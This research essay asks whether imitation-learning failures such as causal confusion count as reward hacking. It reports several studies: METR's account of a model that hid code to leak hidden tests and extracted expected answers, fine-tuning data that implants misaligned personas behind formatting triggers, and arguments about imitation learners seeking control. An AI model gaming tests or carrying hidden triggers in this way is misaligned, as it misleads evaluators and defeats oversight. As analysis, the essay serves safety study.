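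The trait can also return when a prompt resembles the one used in training. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a system prompt that asked for such answers. With that prompt, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In the second case, a prompt that asked for right answers caused no misalignment. Training on its own answers therefore helped GPT-4.1 but did not solve the problem. The same approach helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B.

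### What a reviewer would have to accept

Reviewers who judge answers one at a time miss patterns that appear only across answers. Dubiński and colleagues used a dataset with 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. One of the 90 gives Wagner as a favorite composer, which no reviewer would reject. After ordinary training on this data, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question included a formatting instruction that the 90 examples shared. A reviewer could find this pattern by asking what kind of person would have given all 90 answers. The Reddit data have a similar problem, because the slant comes from the proportion of right-leaning documents rather than from any single one.

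To be acceptable, an example also has to fit the prompt it is paired with in training. Insecure code that a teacher asked for becomes a bad answer if the prompt is changed to one from a customer who didn't ask for it. Developers who remove or rewrite a prompt after a model has answered it therefore need to check the answer again, including the reasoning. In the experiment with faulty tests, such a check could have removed the reasoning about how to pass them, but might not have removed the whole effect if the programs themselves carried a trait.

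Reviewers cannot rule out subliminal learning by reading the data, because a list of numbers looks the same whether or not the model that generated it was told to love cats. They also need to know which model produced the examples and what instructions it was given. That record will not show whether a trait has passed to the new model, but it can help reviewers decide what to test for.

Those tests have to include cues from the training data. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with harmless conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the result. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as Python code, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when insecure code made up only a fifth of the data.

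## Which definitions of reward hacking fit a cloned policy

After training on honest programs, a copy of GPT-4o-mini special-cased faulty tests more often than before. That looks like reward hacking, but its training involved no reward. Researchers define reward hacking in several ways, and whether the term fits depends on the definition. Four of the failures described so far serve as test cases:

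- *The brake-light car* brakes only when the light on its dashboard is on, so it never brakes on the road.
- *The car that never starts* repeats its last action. It stops at a red light and stays there after the light turns green.
- *The confident imitator* is a language model that copies the layout and assured tone of ChatGPT's answers but gets facts wrong.
- *The test-passing model* is the copy of GPT-4o-mini.

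### A clear case of a hacked score

Discussions of reward hacking often start from *Goodhart's law*, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) states as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The name refers to a 1975 work by the economist Charles Goodhart. The law also applies outside AI, and *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives the example of universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective.

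METR (2026), which tests the capabilities of AI models, reported a clear case of reward hacking in June 2026. It ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*). In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

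METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task does not allow. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software, though it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate. The estimate depends heavily on how the cheating is counted:

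| Detected cheating counts as | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, but METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

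This is a clear case of reward hacking because the score comes from the model's own runs, and METR could see that the same actions raised the score and bypassed the task.

### Two rewards that rank policies differently

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* gives a formal definition in terms of *return*, the total reward a policy can expect to collect when it runs. If R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, the return of a policy π is

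J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

where F(s, a) is the number of times the policy can expect to be in state s and take action a. (Later steps may count for less.) Two reward functions are *hackable* over a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ raises the return on one reward and lowers it on the other.

The paper illustrates this with a cleaning robot. Its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each. If the robot's reward covers only the attic, the two rewards are hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the robot's reward and 1 on the owner's, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and 2. If the robot's reward covers the attic and the bedroom, the two rewards never rank two choices of rooms in opposite orders.

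Two rewards are hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise one reward while lowering the other, whether or not training ever produces such a switch. Nearly every pair of rewards is hackable when all policies are allowed, so knowing that a pair is hackable reveals little about what a particular policy has done.

For the test-passing model, the two natural rewards are the number of tests passed and the number of correct programs. On a task with a faulty test, they rank a correct program and one special-cased to pass the test in opposite order. The faulty test alone therefore makes the rewards hackable, whether or not anyone has trained a model. The same goes for the confident imitator if hurried raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one.

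### A proxy that fails when a policy is optimized for it

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a good definition should also exclude rewards that never had anything to do with the aim, and specify how badly a policy has to do before the result counts as hacking. They use a *base policy* for both, meaning some existing behavior such as typical human driving.

A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy:

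J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

In one simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, a few self-driving cars influence the traffic on a highway. The true reward is the negative of everyone's total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary traffic, the two are correlated. But when the researchers optimized the cars for average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps. Highway traffic moved freely while everyone on the ramps waited, and the true reward fell from about −2,280 to −57,380.

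*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one based on reversals. A proxy can rank some policies wrongly and still pass, as long as the policy that maximizes it does at least as well as the base policy.

This definition, unlike the earlier one, depends on how the policy was trained. Nobody optimized the test-passing model for tests passed or the confident imitator for its ratings, so neither qualifies. A model trained by reinforcement learning on test results would qualify if it ended up writing fewer correct programs than before. METR's measurement isn't enough to determine whether GPT-5.6 Sol meets the definition, because that depends on what OpenAI rewarded in training.

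### Why held-out likelihood is not a return

For the two cars, the obvious candidate for a proxy is the score that training did maximize, the probability of the recorded actions. On held-out recordings, this score is

L(π) = Σ E(s, a) · log π(a|s)

where E(s, a) is the number of times the expert took action a in state s. It differs from a return in two ways. The counts belong to the expert and stay the same whatever the policy does. And log π(a|s) is not a payment for taking an action, since it depends on the policy's own probabilities.

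Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe the same mismatch in simulators that learn from data. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still get one crucial event wrong, and a policy trained in it can learn to trigger that event repeatedly.

A genuine reward that resembles the likelihood would give 1 point whenever the policy does what the driver would have done. In the earlier invented figures, the policy that follows the light would score 99% on the driver's frames but only 90% on its own, and the policy that watches the road would score 97% on both. Only the score on a policy's own frames is a return, and it ranks the two policies correctly. The ranking therefore reverses because the same reward is measured on different frames, not because the reward conflicts with the aim.

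The definition by Laidlaw and colleagues is also hard to apply to a clone, because the natural base policy is the expert. An expert who always takes the same action in the same state matches itself in every frame, so the reward for matching is constant over the expert's runs. Its correlation with any other quantity is then undefined, because the formula divides by its standard deviation, which is zero. The expert's return would also be a poor threshold, since a clone that fell short only because it had too few demonstrations would count as a hacker.

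Even so, the two failures resemble each other. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that a correlation measured under a base policy leaves the true reward unconstrained in states that policy never visits. Held-out likelihood likewise doesn't measure how a cloned policy behaves in states the expert never visits. But the traffic policy kept earning a high proxy reward, because average speed stayed high when the ramps were blocked. The brake-light car earns no comparable reward on the road, and if someone scored its agreement with a careful driver there, the score would drop.

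One could loosen the definition based on reversals to allow any score in place of the first return. It would then cover the brake-light car and the Pong clone that had a lower held-out loss but also a lower reward than its rival. However, it would also cover any pair of driving models in which the model that predicted better drove worse, so it would describe little more than an imperfect test. The theorems about hackable rewards would not apply either, since they rely on the return being a weighted sum of the policy's own visit counts.

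Dann and colleagues use a broader term, *proxy hacking*, which covers reward hacking and the exploitation of errors in learned simulators. But the score a policy exploits in a simulator is still the return it earns there. Goodhart's law is broad enough to cover held-out likelihood because it applies to any measure, but it also implies that the measure fails because someone made it a target.

### Behavior that a flawed reward would favor

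Many writers use "reward hacking" more loosely. Wang, Tian and colleagues list goal misgeneralization among its "synonymous or closely related" names, and they describe exaggerated length, politeness and formatting as the most common form of reward hacking. Their survey covers models trained on proxy rewards, but a model that only imitated examples can show the same features. In the loosest usage, behavior is reward hacking if it looks like something a flawed reward would favor, whatever produced it.

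Both language models qualify under the loose usage. Hurried raters would reward the confident imitator's tone, and a score based on faulty tests would reward special-casing. The two cars also qualify, because the one that never brakes looks as if someone had rewarded it for speed and the one that never starts looks as if someone had rewarded it for avoiding collisions, though neither reward existed. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* cites a proof that a suitable reward can make any desired behavior optimal, so the loose usage excludes nothing unless it is limited to rewards that someone might plausibly have used.

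Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, use the term broadly. One of their six categories of reward hacking, "objective misalignment", includes navigation agents that take inefficient routes. Their detector for this category flags runs whose actions are improbable compared with normal behavior, and it does not use the reward. It would probably miss the car that never starts, because braking for many frames in a row is normal in recordings of city traffic. Shihab and colleagues also list imitation learning among the existing remedies for reward hacking.

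### Goal misgeneralization

A policy can fail even when its reward was correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles on its way to the right end but generally ignored the coin. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

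They define *goal misgeneralization* as low reward in a new environment together with behavior that looks goal-directed. Write τ for a record of everything that happens in one run. Behavior is goal-directed if, on average over the policy's runs,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

The left side is the probability of the run if the policy is pursuing some goal, averaged over many possible goals. The right side is the run's probability if the policy is a fixed rule with no goal, averaged over many possible rules.

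Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea to any learning method. Their definition has three conditions, all of which apply to the new situation:

- The model is capable of what the intended goal requires. This means that it could quickly learn to do it, for example with a better prompt or a little fine-tuning.
- Its behavior does not fit the intended goal.
- Its behavior fits some other goal.

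The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally. It doesn't require a reward either, so it can apply to imitation. In one example, an assistant learns to book flights from a traveler's past choices. Those choices clearly show that she wants to avoid stopovers, but they don't show whether she prefers cheap daytime flights or expensive night flights. She prefers the daytime flights, but the assistant infers that she prefers the night flights and later books the one she would like least. In another example, Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with ten sample dialogues about arithmetic where the computer always asked for two unknown values before answering. When they then asked for 6 + 2, the model replied "What's 6?"

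Both definitions exclude a policy that stops working. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent that could navigate well got stuck when they turned its view upside down, which they do not count as goal misgeneralization. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls such cases *capability misgeneralization*. The distinction matters because making a policy more skillful tends to help with capability misgeneralization but can make things worse if the policy is pursuing the wrong goal.

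Many causally confused policies fail in this incompetent way. The Walker2d clone that fell over and the HalfCheetah clones that never moved were not achieving anything else instead. The car that never starts moving isn't either, since a rule that always brakes predicts its behavior perfectly and standing still takes no skill.

The brake-light car is harder to classify. It may steer well, but its braking fits only the goal of never braking. Shah and colleagues looked for examples in which the unintended goal was a non-trivial task, which would exclude this one. But they also say that spurious correlations in image classification can be viewed as goal misgeneralization. On that view, a program that was meant to find malignant skin lesions but responded to rulers in the photographs had the goal of detecting rulers. By the same reasoning, the car has the goal of matching its brake to the light.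 Langosco and colleagues are more cautious and say that capability failures and goal failures are hard to tell apart in supervised learning, which includes behavior cloning.

Some cloned policies clearly fit. When Kim and colleagues swapped the camera views, their robot policy kept its skills but often used them to carry out a task that had been paired with that view in training, instead of the one in the instruction.

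For the confident imitator, the answer depends on the intended goal. If the goal is to state the correct fact and the model never learned it, the model lacks the capability. If the goal is to be honest, the model could perhaps quickly learn to admit ignorance, and its confident guess would then be consistent with pursuing the goal of sounding like ChatGPT. But the model also makes mistakes on ordinary prompts, so we don't need a new kind of situation to explain its mistakes.

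In the usual examples of goal misgeneralization, the unintended goal also fits the behavior that training encouraged. For example, an agent that runs to the end of the level gets the coin throughout training. The test-passing model is competent, since it can write both honest and special-cased programs, but "pass every test" does not fit the honest programs in its training data, which fail the faulty tests. The new tasks also came from the same source as the old ones.

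### Shortcut learning

The widest of the established terms is *shortcut learning*, from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They classify the rules a network can learn by where those rules work:

| Kind of rule | Training data | New data from the same source | Systematically different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | works | fails | fails |
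| Shortcut | works | works | fails |
| Intended rule | works | works | works |

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than chance once the positions no longer matched the shapes, because it had learned to classify the shapes by their position instead of their appearance.

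Both cars fit this definition closely, since their rules work on new recordings and fail on the road. The definition does not require a reward, a goal or any remaining competence. It also does not explain why a rule fails, whereas causal confusion attributes the failure to the policy acting on something that did not influence the expert.

Whether the confident imitator has learned a shortcut depends on the test. It does well on new prompts when judged by held-out loss or a quick rating, but badly when someone checks the facts, even when the prompts come from the same source. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people decide which rule is intended, and the choice of test here partly reflects that decision.

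Special-casing is not a shortcut in this sense, because a model that special-cases its programs would not fit the honest programs it was trained on, or held-out programs of the same kind. It is a shortcut only in the everyday sense that it can pass the tests without solving the task.

### The definitions applied to the four cases

| Definition | Brake-light car | Car that never starts | Confident imitator | Test-passing model |
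|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rewards rank some policies in opposite order | does not apply to held-out likelihood, which is not a return | does not apply, for the same reason | true of ratings and correctness, but training used no ratings | true of tests passed and correctness, but training did not reward passing tests |
| A policy optimized for a correlated proxy does worse than the base policy | no suitable proxy | no suitable proxy | no, because nobody optimized it for ratings | no, because nobody optimized it for passing tests |
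| The behavior looks like something a flawed reward would favor | yes, a reward for speed | yes, a reward for avoiding collisions | yes, a reward based on quick ratings | yes, a reward based on faulty tests |
| Goal misgeneralization | only if following the light counts as a goal | no, because it shows no competence | possibly, if the intended goal is honesty | partly, but the unintended goal does not fit the training examples |
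| Shortcut learning | yes | yes | depends on the test | no |

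## Is the copied cue a proxy under optimization?

Most definitions of reward hacking exclude a cloned policy that acts on the wrong cue, because it earns no reward for doing so. The two failures might still have the same source. The argument for this has four premises:

1. Behavior cloning maximizes a score that developers can measure, the likelihood of the expert's recorded actions, in place of an aim that they don't measure, such as driving well.
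2. Some policies have a higher score than others but serve the aim less well.
3. Training produces these policies because of their higher score.
4. Reward hacking matters because training favors high-scoring policies at the expense of the aim.

If all four hold, causal confusion deserves the same concern as reward hacking, whatever we call it.

Two things here could be called proxies: the training score, which stands in for good driving, and the brake light, which stands in for the pedestrian. Only the training score is optimized. Training adjusts the car to predict the driver, not to control the light, and changing the light would not improve its score. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe a different case in models trained by reinforcement learning. If people's ratings tend to go up with the length of an answer, training on those ratings rewards length, and the model writes longer answers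 because that is easier than writing better ones. The model inflates a cue that misleads the raters, whereas the brake light misleads only the policy itself. The argument that copying the cue is reward hacking therefore has to rest on the training score.

### Cloning written as reinforcement learning

Cloning has the same training update as a reinforcement learner with a particular reward, so the first premise can be defended against the objection that cloning has no reward.

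Suppose the policy π is in situation s, where the expert took action a\*. A *policy-gradient* method samples an action a from the policy, gives it a reward r(a), and changes the policy in the direction r(a) · ∇log π(a|s). The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the change in the policy's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. Averaged over the actions the policy might sample, the update is

Σ π(a|s) · r(a) · ∇log π(a|s)

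Now let the reward be

r(a) = 1{a = a\*} / π(a|s)

where 1{a = a\*} is 1 if the sampled action matches the expert's and 0 if it doesn't. Every term in the sum disappears except the one for a\*, and there the two probabilities cancel:

π(a\*|s) · (1 / π(a\*|s)) · ∇log π(a\*|s) = ∇log π(a\*|s)

The right-hand side is the cloning update for this example.

To check this with two actions, suppose the driver braked and the policy gives braking a probability of 20%. A single parameter z sets this probability through the logistic function, so the log probability of braking rises with z at a rate of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, which is the cloning update. The policy-gradient method samples braking 20% of the time, gives it a reward of 1/0.2 = 5, and makes an update of 5 × 0.8 = 4. Otherwise the reward is 0 and z does not change. The average update is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, the same as with cloning.

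Several recent papers use this identity to improve supervised fine-tuning. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives it for whole answers, and *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds on it. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) derives it for single tokens. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes fine-tuning as a policy gradient on a fixed dataset in which every recorded action has an *advantage* of 1. The advantage normally measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state.

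The identity weakens the objection, since cloning changes the policy exactly as a reward for matching the recording would. But the average value of this reward is always π(a\*|s) × 1/π(a\*|s) = 1, so training cannot increase it. If the recorded action is braking and training raises its probability from 20% to 50%, the reward for braking falls from 5 to 2, and the average stays at 1. Li, He and colleagues point out that the two methods share a gradient, but that this gradient is not the derivative of an expected reward. Wu and colleagues call their own description solely a theoretical lens.

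### What changes with an ordinary reward for matching

An ordinary reward would be 1 for every match. In the two-action example, the average update would then be 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, in the same direction as the cloning update but a fifth of the size. The two objectives can also lead to different policies. If the driver brakes in 95 of 100 frames that look the same to the policy, cloning trains the policy toward braking 95% of the time, while the ordinary reward is highest if the policy always brakes.

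Wu and colleagues tested what amounts to a token-level version of this change. Their method multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives that token, which removes the factor 1/π. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average score on five tests was 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after training with the new method. The four other models they tried also did better with the new method than with ordinary fine-tuning.

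The gain may not come from correcting a faulty reward. Wu and colleagues sampled the models' answers at random, so a model that puts more probability on its preferred token will make fewer slips. Li, He and colleagues got a similar gain with no reward for matching. They fine-tuned the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, then froze it and trained small adjustable weights on top of it only to make its predictions more certain. The average score rose from 15.5% to 37.8%, whereas more fine-tuning on recorded solutions raised it to only 16.3%. Gan and colleagues also measured a smaller advantage for Wu and colleagues' method. On a set of mathematics problems, they report 60.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 64.4% with the new method, whereas Wu and colleagues reported 43.8% and 64.9% on a similar set.

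Researchers disagree about the effect of the factor 1/π. Wu et al. and Gan et al. argue that it makes training unstable, because it becomes very large when the model gives the recorded token a low probability. Li, He et al. reply that the low chance of sampling that token cancels it. In the two-action example, the cloning update is 1 minus the probability of braking, so it never exceeds 1, however unlikely braking was.

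Removing the factor would probably make causal confusion worse. When the driver starts to brake, the light is still off, and a policy that follows the light might give braking a probability of 1%. The update for this frame is 0.99 with cloning but about 0.01 with the new method. The policy most needs to learn from frames like this, where the light predicts the wrong action. Li, He and colleagues describe the general difficulty that a recorded token may have a low probability either because it is wrong or because it contains something new.

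### No exploration and no outcomes

The identity averages over actions the policy might take, but the policy never carries them out, so nobody observes what would have followed. Each example also starts from what the expert saw or wrote.

An action that differs from the recording gets a reward of 0 even if it would have worked just as well, a problem Gan and colleagues call single-path dependency. A recorded action gets full credit even if it was a mistake. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) notes that fine-tuning treats every token from the expert as a gold standard, and *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that it treats all recorded answers as equally and maximally good. Gan and colleagues' method adds a comparison between several answers to the same question, some from the expert and some from the model. Fixed rules assign each answer a reward, and training favors answers that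 score above the group's average.

Without exploration, training cannot discover an exploit and reinforce it. Suppose a model special-cases a faulty test in 1% of the programs it writes. If it tries 10 programs, there is a 10% chance that at least one cheats. If it tries 500, the chance is over 99%. Reinforcement learning that rewards passing the test will then make such programs more common. Cloning on honest programs never gives credit to a program that cheats, no matter how many such programs the model could have written.

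*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reaches the same formula from the opposite direction, by simplifying a reinforcement learning algorithm and using a reward of either 0 or 1. The update then has the form of supervised fine-tuning, but the training examples are the model's own rewarded answers instead of a fixed dataset. The same formula can therefore describe both a method that finds new ways to score well and one that doesn't.

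The first premise therefore holds in a limited form. Cloning maximizes a measurable score in place of an unmeasured aim, but the score depends on how well the policy fits a fixed record, not on the effects of the policy's actions.

### Does the score favor the wrong policy?

The evidence for the second premise is good. In both Pong and *Grand Theft Auto V*, the policies that predicted the expert's actions better did worse when they were in control.

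The third premise, that training produces such policies because they score well, is true in some cases but not others. In the invented brake-light recording, a policy that follows the light predicts the driver's actions better than one that watches the road and sometimes misreads it, so training favors the first policy. A developer who then picks a model by its held-out loss selects for it again.

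The robot that reaches for the spot beside the bowl is different, because the rule that uses the bowl scores exactly the same as the rule that uses the cup. Which rule the network learns therefore depends on something other than the score, such as which object is easier for the network to recognize.

In the experiment with faulty tests, special-casing even lowered the model's training score, because a model that special-cases gives the honest recorded programs a lower probability. Training had favored something else in the examples, perhaps the reasoning about how to pass the tests, and the model learned to cheat as a side effect.

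Causal confusion therefore most closely resembles reward hacking in cases like the brake light, where the wrong policy scores higher than the right one. The confident imitator is similar, because format and tone affect many more tokens than a fact does.

### What happens as the score improves

The strongest reason to distinguish causal confusion from reward hacking is that they respond differently to better optimization. If the recordings cover every situation and no cause is hidden, a policy with a perfect score acts like the expert, so improving the score eventually eliminates the confusion. But optimizing a flawed reward harder tends to make reward hacking worse.

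The brake-light recording shows how the cure works. In five of its frames, the driver starts to brake while the light is still off, and in 895 the light is off and the driver doesn't brake. Suppose the policy combines the light with its view of the road in the best possible way, picks the more probable action, and misreads a share r of frames at random. Among the frames in which the light is off but the road seems to require braking, 5(1 − r) are real starts of braking and 895r are misreadings. Braking is the more probable action only if

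5(1 − r) > 895r

which means that r has to be below 5/900, or about 0.56%.

| Share of frames misread | Correct actions on held-out recordings | Starts to brake for a visible pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99.2% | never |
| 0.6% | 99.4% | never |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | in 99.5% of frames |
| 0% | 100% | always |

More recordings help here only if they teach the network to read the road better. A developer might miss the problem because accuracy on recordings rises by only about 0.1 percentage points between the second and third rows of the table, even though the car goes from never braking to braking almost every time.

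With a flawed reward, by contrast, Wang and colleagues describe reward and quality rising together early in training. Stronger optimization then pushes the model toward outputs unlike those on which developers built the reward, and there superficial features dominate the score. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, warn that if the reward differs from what the designers want even rarely, the situations the learner brings about can be very bad. Reinforcement learning can make those rare cases common because it favors actions that lead to them when they yield more reward. Cloning creates no such incentive. If a driver makes an unexplained mistake in 1% of frames, the best cloned policy makes it in about 1% of similar frames.

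"More optimization" can mean several things in behavioral cloning, and not all of them help. Varied recordings and a network that recognizes the scene more accurately bring the policy closer to the expert. Training longer on the same recordings may not, as in the openpilot study, and more demonstrations of the same kind did not fix all the confounded policies in de Haan and colleagues' experiments.

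### When a perfect score is still wrong

The difference disappears when a hidden cause affects both the expert's actions and the policy's inputs. Spencer and colleagues, who otherwise reject the causal explanation, agree that a cloned policy then performs poorly even with unlimited data.

In the earlier example of the traveler whose compass the wind deflects, we can calculate how the score diverges from the aim. A policy that ignores the compass takes the sheltered route two times out of three, as the expert does. Its average log loss on the demonstrations is 0.64. A policy that copies the expert's probabilities for each compass reading lowers the loss to 0.52, the lowest value possible with these inputs.

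| Policy | Log loss on demonstrations | Success in training conditions | Success in stronger wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the compass | 0.64 | 75.0% | 58.3% |
| Best prediction from the compass | 0.52 | 72.1% | 51.7% |

In this case, the highest-scoring policy is worse than a lower-scoring one, and adding demonstrations only makes training find the worse policy more reliably. This is very similar to training on a flawed reward.

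Another problem arises when all the examples share a feature, such as the bowl beside the cup, because a wrong rule can then get the same perfect score as the right one. Wang and colleagues describe a similar weakness in rewards, which may give the same score to a valid proof and an invented one. In both cases, the right behavior is among the highest-scoring options, but nothing ensures that training produces it.

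Whether the optimum is good therefore doesn't distinguish cloning from reinforcement learning in general. Optimizing a reward harder also helps if the reward is correct. A cloning score resembles a correct reward when coverage is full and no cause is hidden, but a hidden cause makes it resemble a flawed reward.

The remaining difference is how far the optimal policy can depart from demonstrated behavior. On inputs that appear in the recordings, the best cloned policy takes each action as often as the expert does. In the compass example, this lowered success under training conditions by 2.9 percentage points. A policy that maximizes a flawed reward has no such constraint and may do something nobody has ever demonstrated, like the self-driving cars that blocked the on-ramps to keep average speed high. But the constraint on the cloned policy applies only to inputs in the recordings. On other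 inputs it can fail completely, like the car that never brakes.

The fourth premise is thus only partly true. Reward hacking is worrying partly because the wrong policy gets selected, but also because more capable learners find more exploits. A clone trained on a fixed record doesn't search for exploits.

### Is imitation safer?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares training methods by how easily the main system could exploit a helper system used to train or check it, and by how much incentive it has to do so. The helper might be a learned model of human preferences that supplies the reward.

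| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | medium | high | high |
| Imitation learning | medium | low | low to medium |
| Testing and inspection tools | low | medium | low to medium |

These ratings are the researchers' subjective judgments. They rate the incentive in imitation learning as low because training only requires matching the demonstrations. They write that the closest thing to reward hacking would be overfitting to the dataset, "a relatively benign failure mode".

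That comparison leaves out causal confusion, which, unlike overfitting, does not show up in an ordinary held-out test. The failure is often easy to see in a trial run, since people soon notice a car that never brakes. But if there is a hidden cause, trial runs show the failure only if their conditions differ from those of the demonstrations.

The incentive also depends on whether the demonstrations are fixed. If a system were rewarded, during its own runs, for acting as a person would in the same situation, it could raise its score by making people easier to predict, for instance by putting them under surveillance. A system that trains only on existing recordings gains nothing this way, because its actions can't change the recordings. Developers can weaken this protection. The essay points out that if they use a testing tool's results to stop a training run or change its settings, they introduce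 some pressure to fool the tool, much as researchers can overfit to a test set by using it repeatedly.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend the broader claim that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human and easy to tell from one, but an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate humans well.

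The weak point in Cohen and Hutter's argument here is what it means to imitate well. Training measures imitation only on recorded situations, where the brake-light car imitates its driver very well, though any passenger could tell the two apart on the road. This barely weakens their conclusion, because a policy that relies on the wrong cue usually fails clumsily, and clumsy failures don't lead to control over humanity. But their argument doesn't rule out ordinary accidents, and they don't claim that it does.

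The doubters whom Cohen and Hutter answer mostly worry that a system might become a powerful planner while learning to predict people, which is a different concern from a hacked score. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that a flexible model trained to imitate human decisions should approximate the process behind them, which involves planning. Human planning is limited and quirky, so a planner without those limits may be simpler to describe. If training favors simple explanations, it could produce the stronger planner.

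Another argument, which Cohen and Hutter trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, starts from the idea that predicting a person accurately may require a system to decide which considerations to attend to. These decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction, and control over humanity and its resources would help with almost any goal. The part of the system that makes the decisions might therefore seek that control.

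Cohen and Hutter reply that the decisions have only ever had effects inside the computation that produces the prediction. A model of the world without outside effects explains everything observed so far and is simpler than one that includes them. A system biased toward simple explanations would adopt the simpler model, and would then have no reason to seek control.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss a more exotic argument by Paul Christiano, who considers it only possibly correct. A predictor has to consider many explanations of where its data come from. One is that intelligent beings elsewhere produced the data, hoping that a predictor would rely on them and later repeat errors they had inserted for their own purposes. Cohen and Hutter answer that such beings would first have to pick out our world from all the worlds they might imitate, so an explanation that picks out our world directly, without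 the beings, is simpler.

Krueger's argument has the same structure as the case of the cup and the bowl. Human-like planning and something stronger both fit the recordings, and they lead to different behavior only in situations that the recordings don't cover. The robot experiments support part of this argument by showing that a network can learn an unintended rule when the demonstrations don't exclude it. They don't show that a network can learn a stronger one, because the unintended rules in those experiments were crude cues, such as a camera angle or whatever object was closest to the wrist camera, and none of them made a policy more capable than its expert.

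## When a score comes back: filters, learned rewards and reinforcement learning

Using a test or a rating to select training examples adds a score to imitation learning, which was meant to work without one. If the test accepts some wrong answers, it is only a proxy for correctness, and the clone learns to produce whatever the test accepts.

Suppose a model writes 100 programs, and a test accepts all the correct ones and some that exploit the test.

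| | Correct | Exploits the test | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy tasks | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 hard tasks | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| All tasks | 45 | 15 | 40 |

Of the 60 programs that pass, 15 are hacks, so hacks make up a quarter of the imitated set and three quarters of the programs for hard tasks. Suppose a clone perfectly reproduces the accepted programs for each kind of task. On 100 new tasks with the same mix, it solves all the easy ones and a quarter of the hard ones. The number of correct programs rises from 45 to 62.5, and the number of hacks from 15 to 37.5.

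Training a model to copy its own accepted answers is a step of optimizing it against the test. On average, the first update is the same as in reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each pass. A filter that keeps only the highest-scoring answer can be more sensitive to errors in the score. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points out that such a filter chooses among the top-ranked candidates, which are closest together, whereas training averages the score over a group of answers.

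### One filter or many rounds of reward

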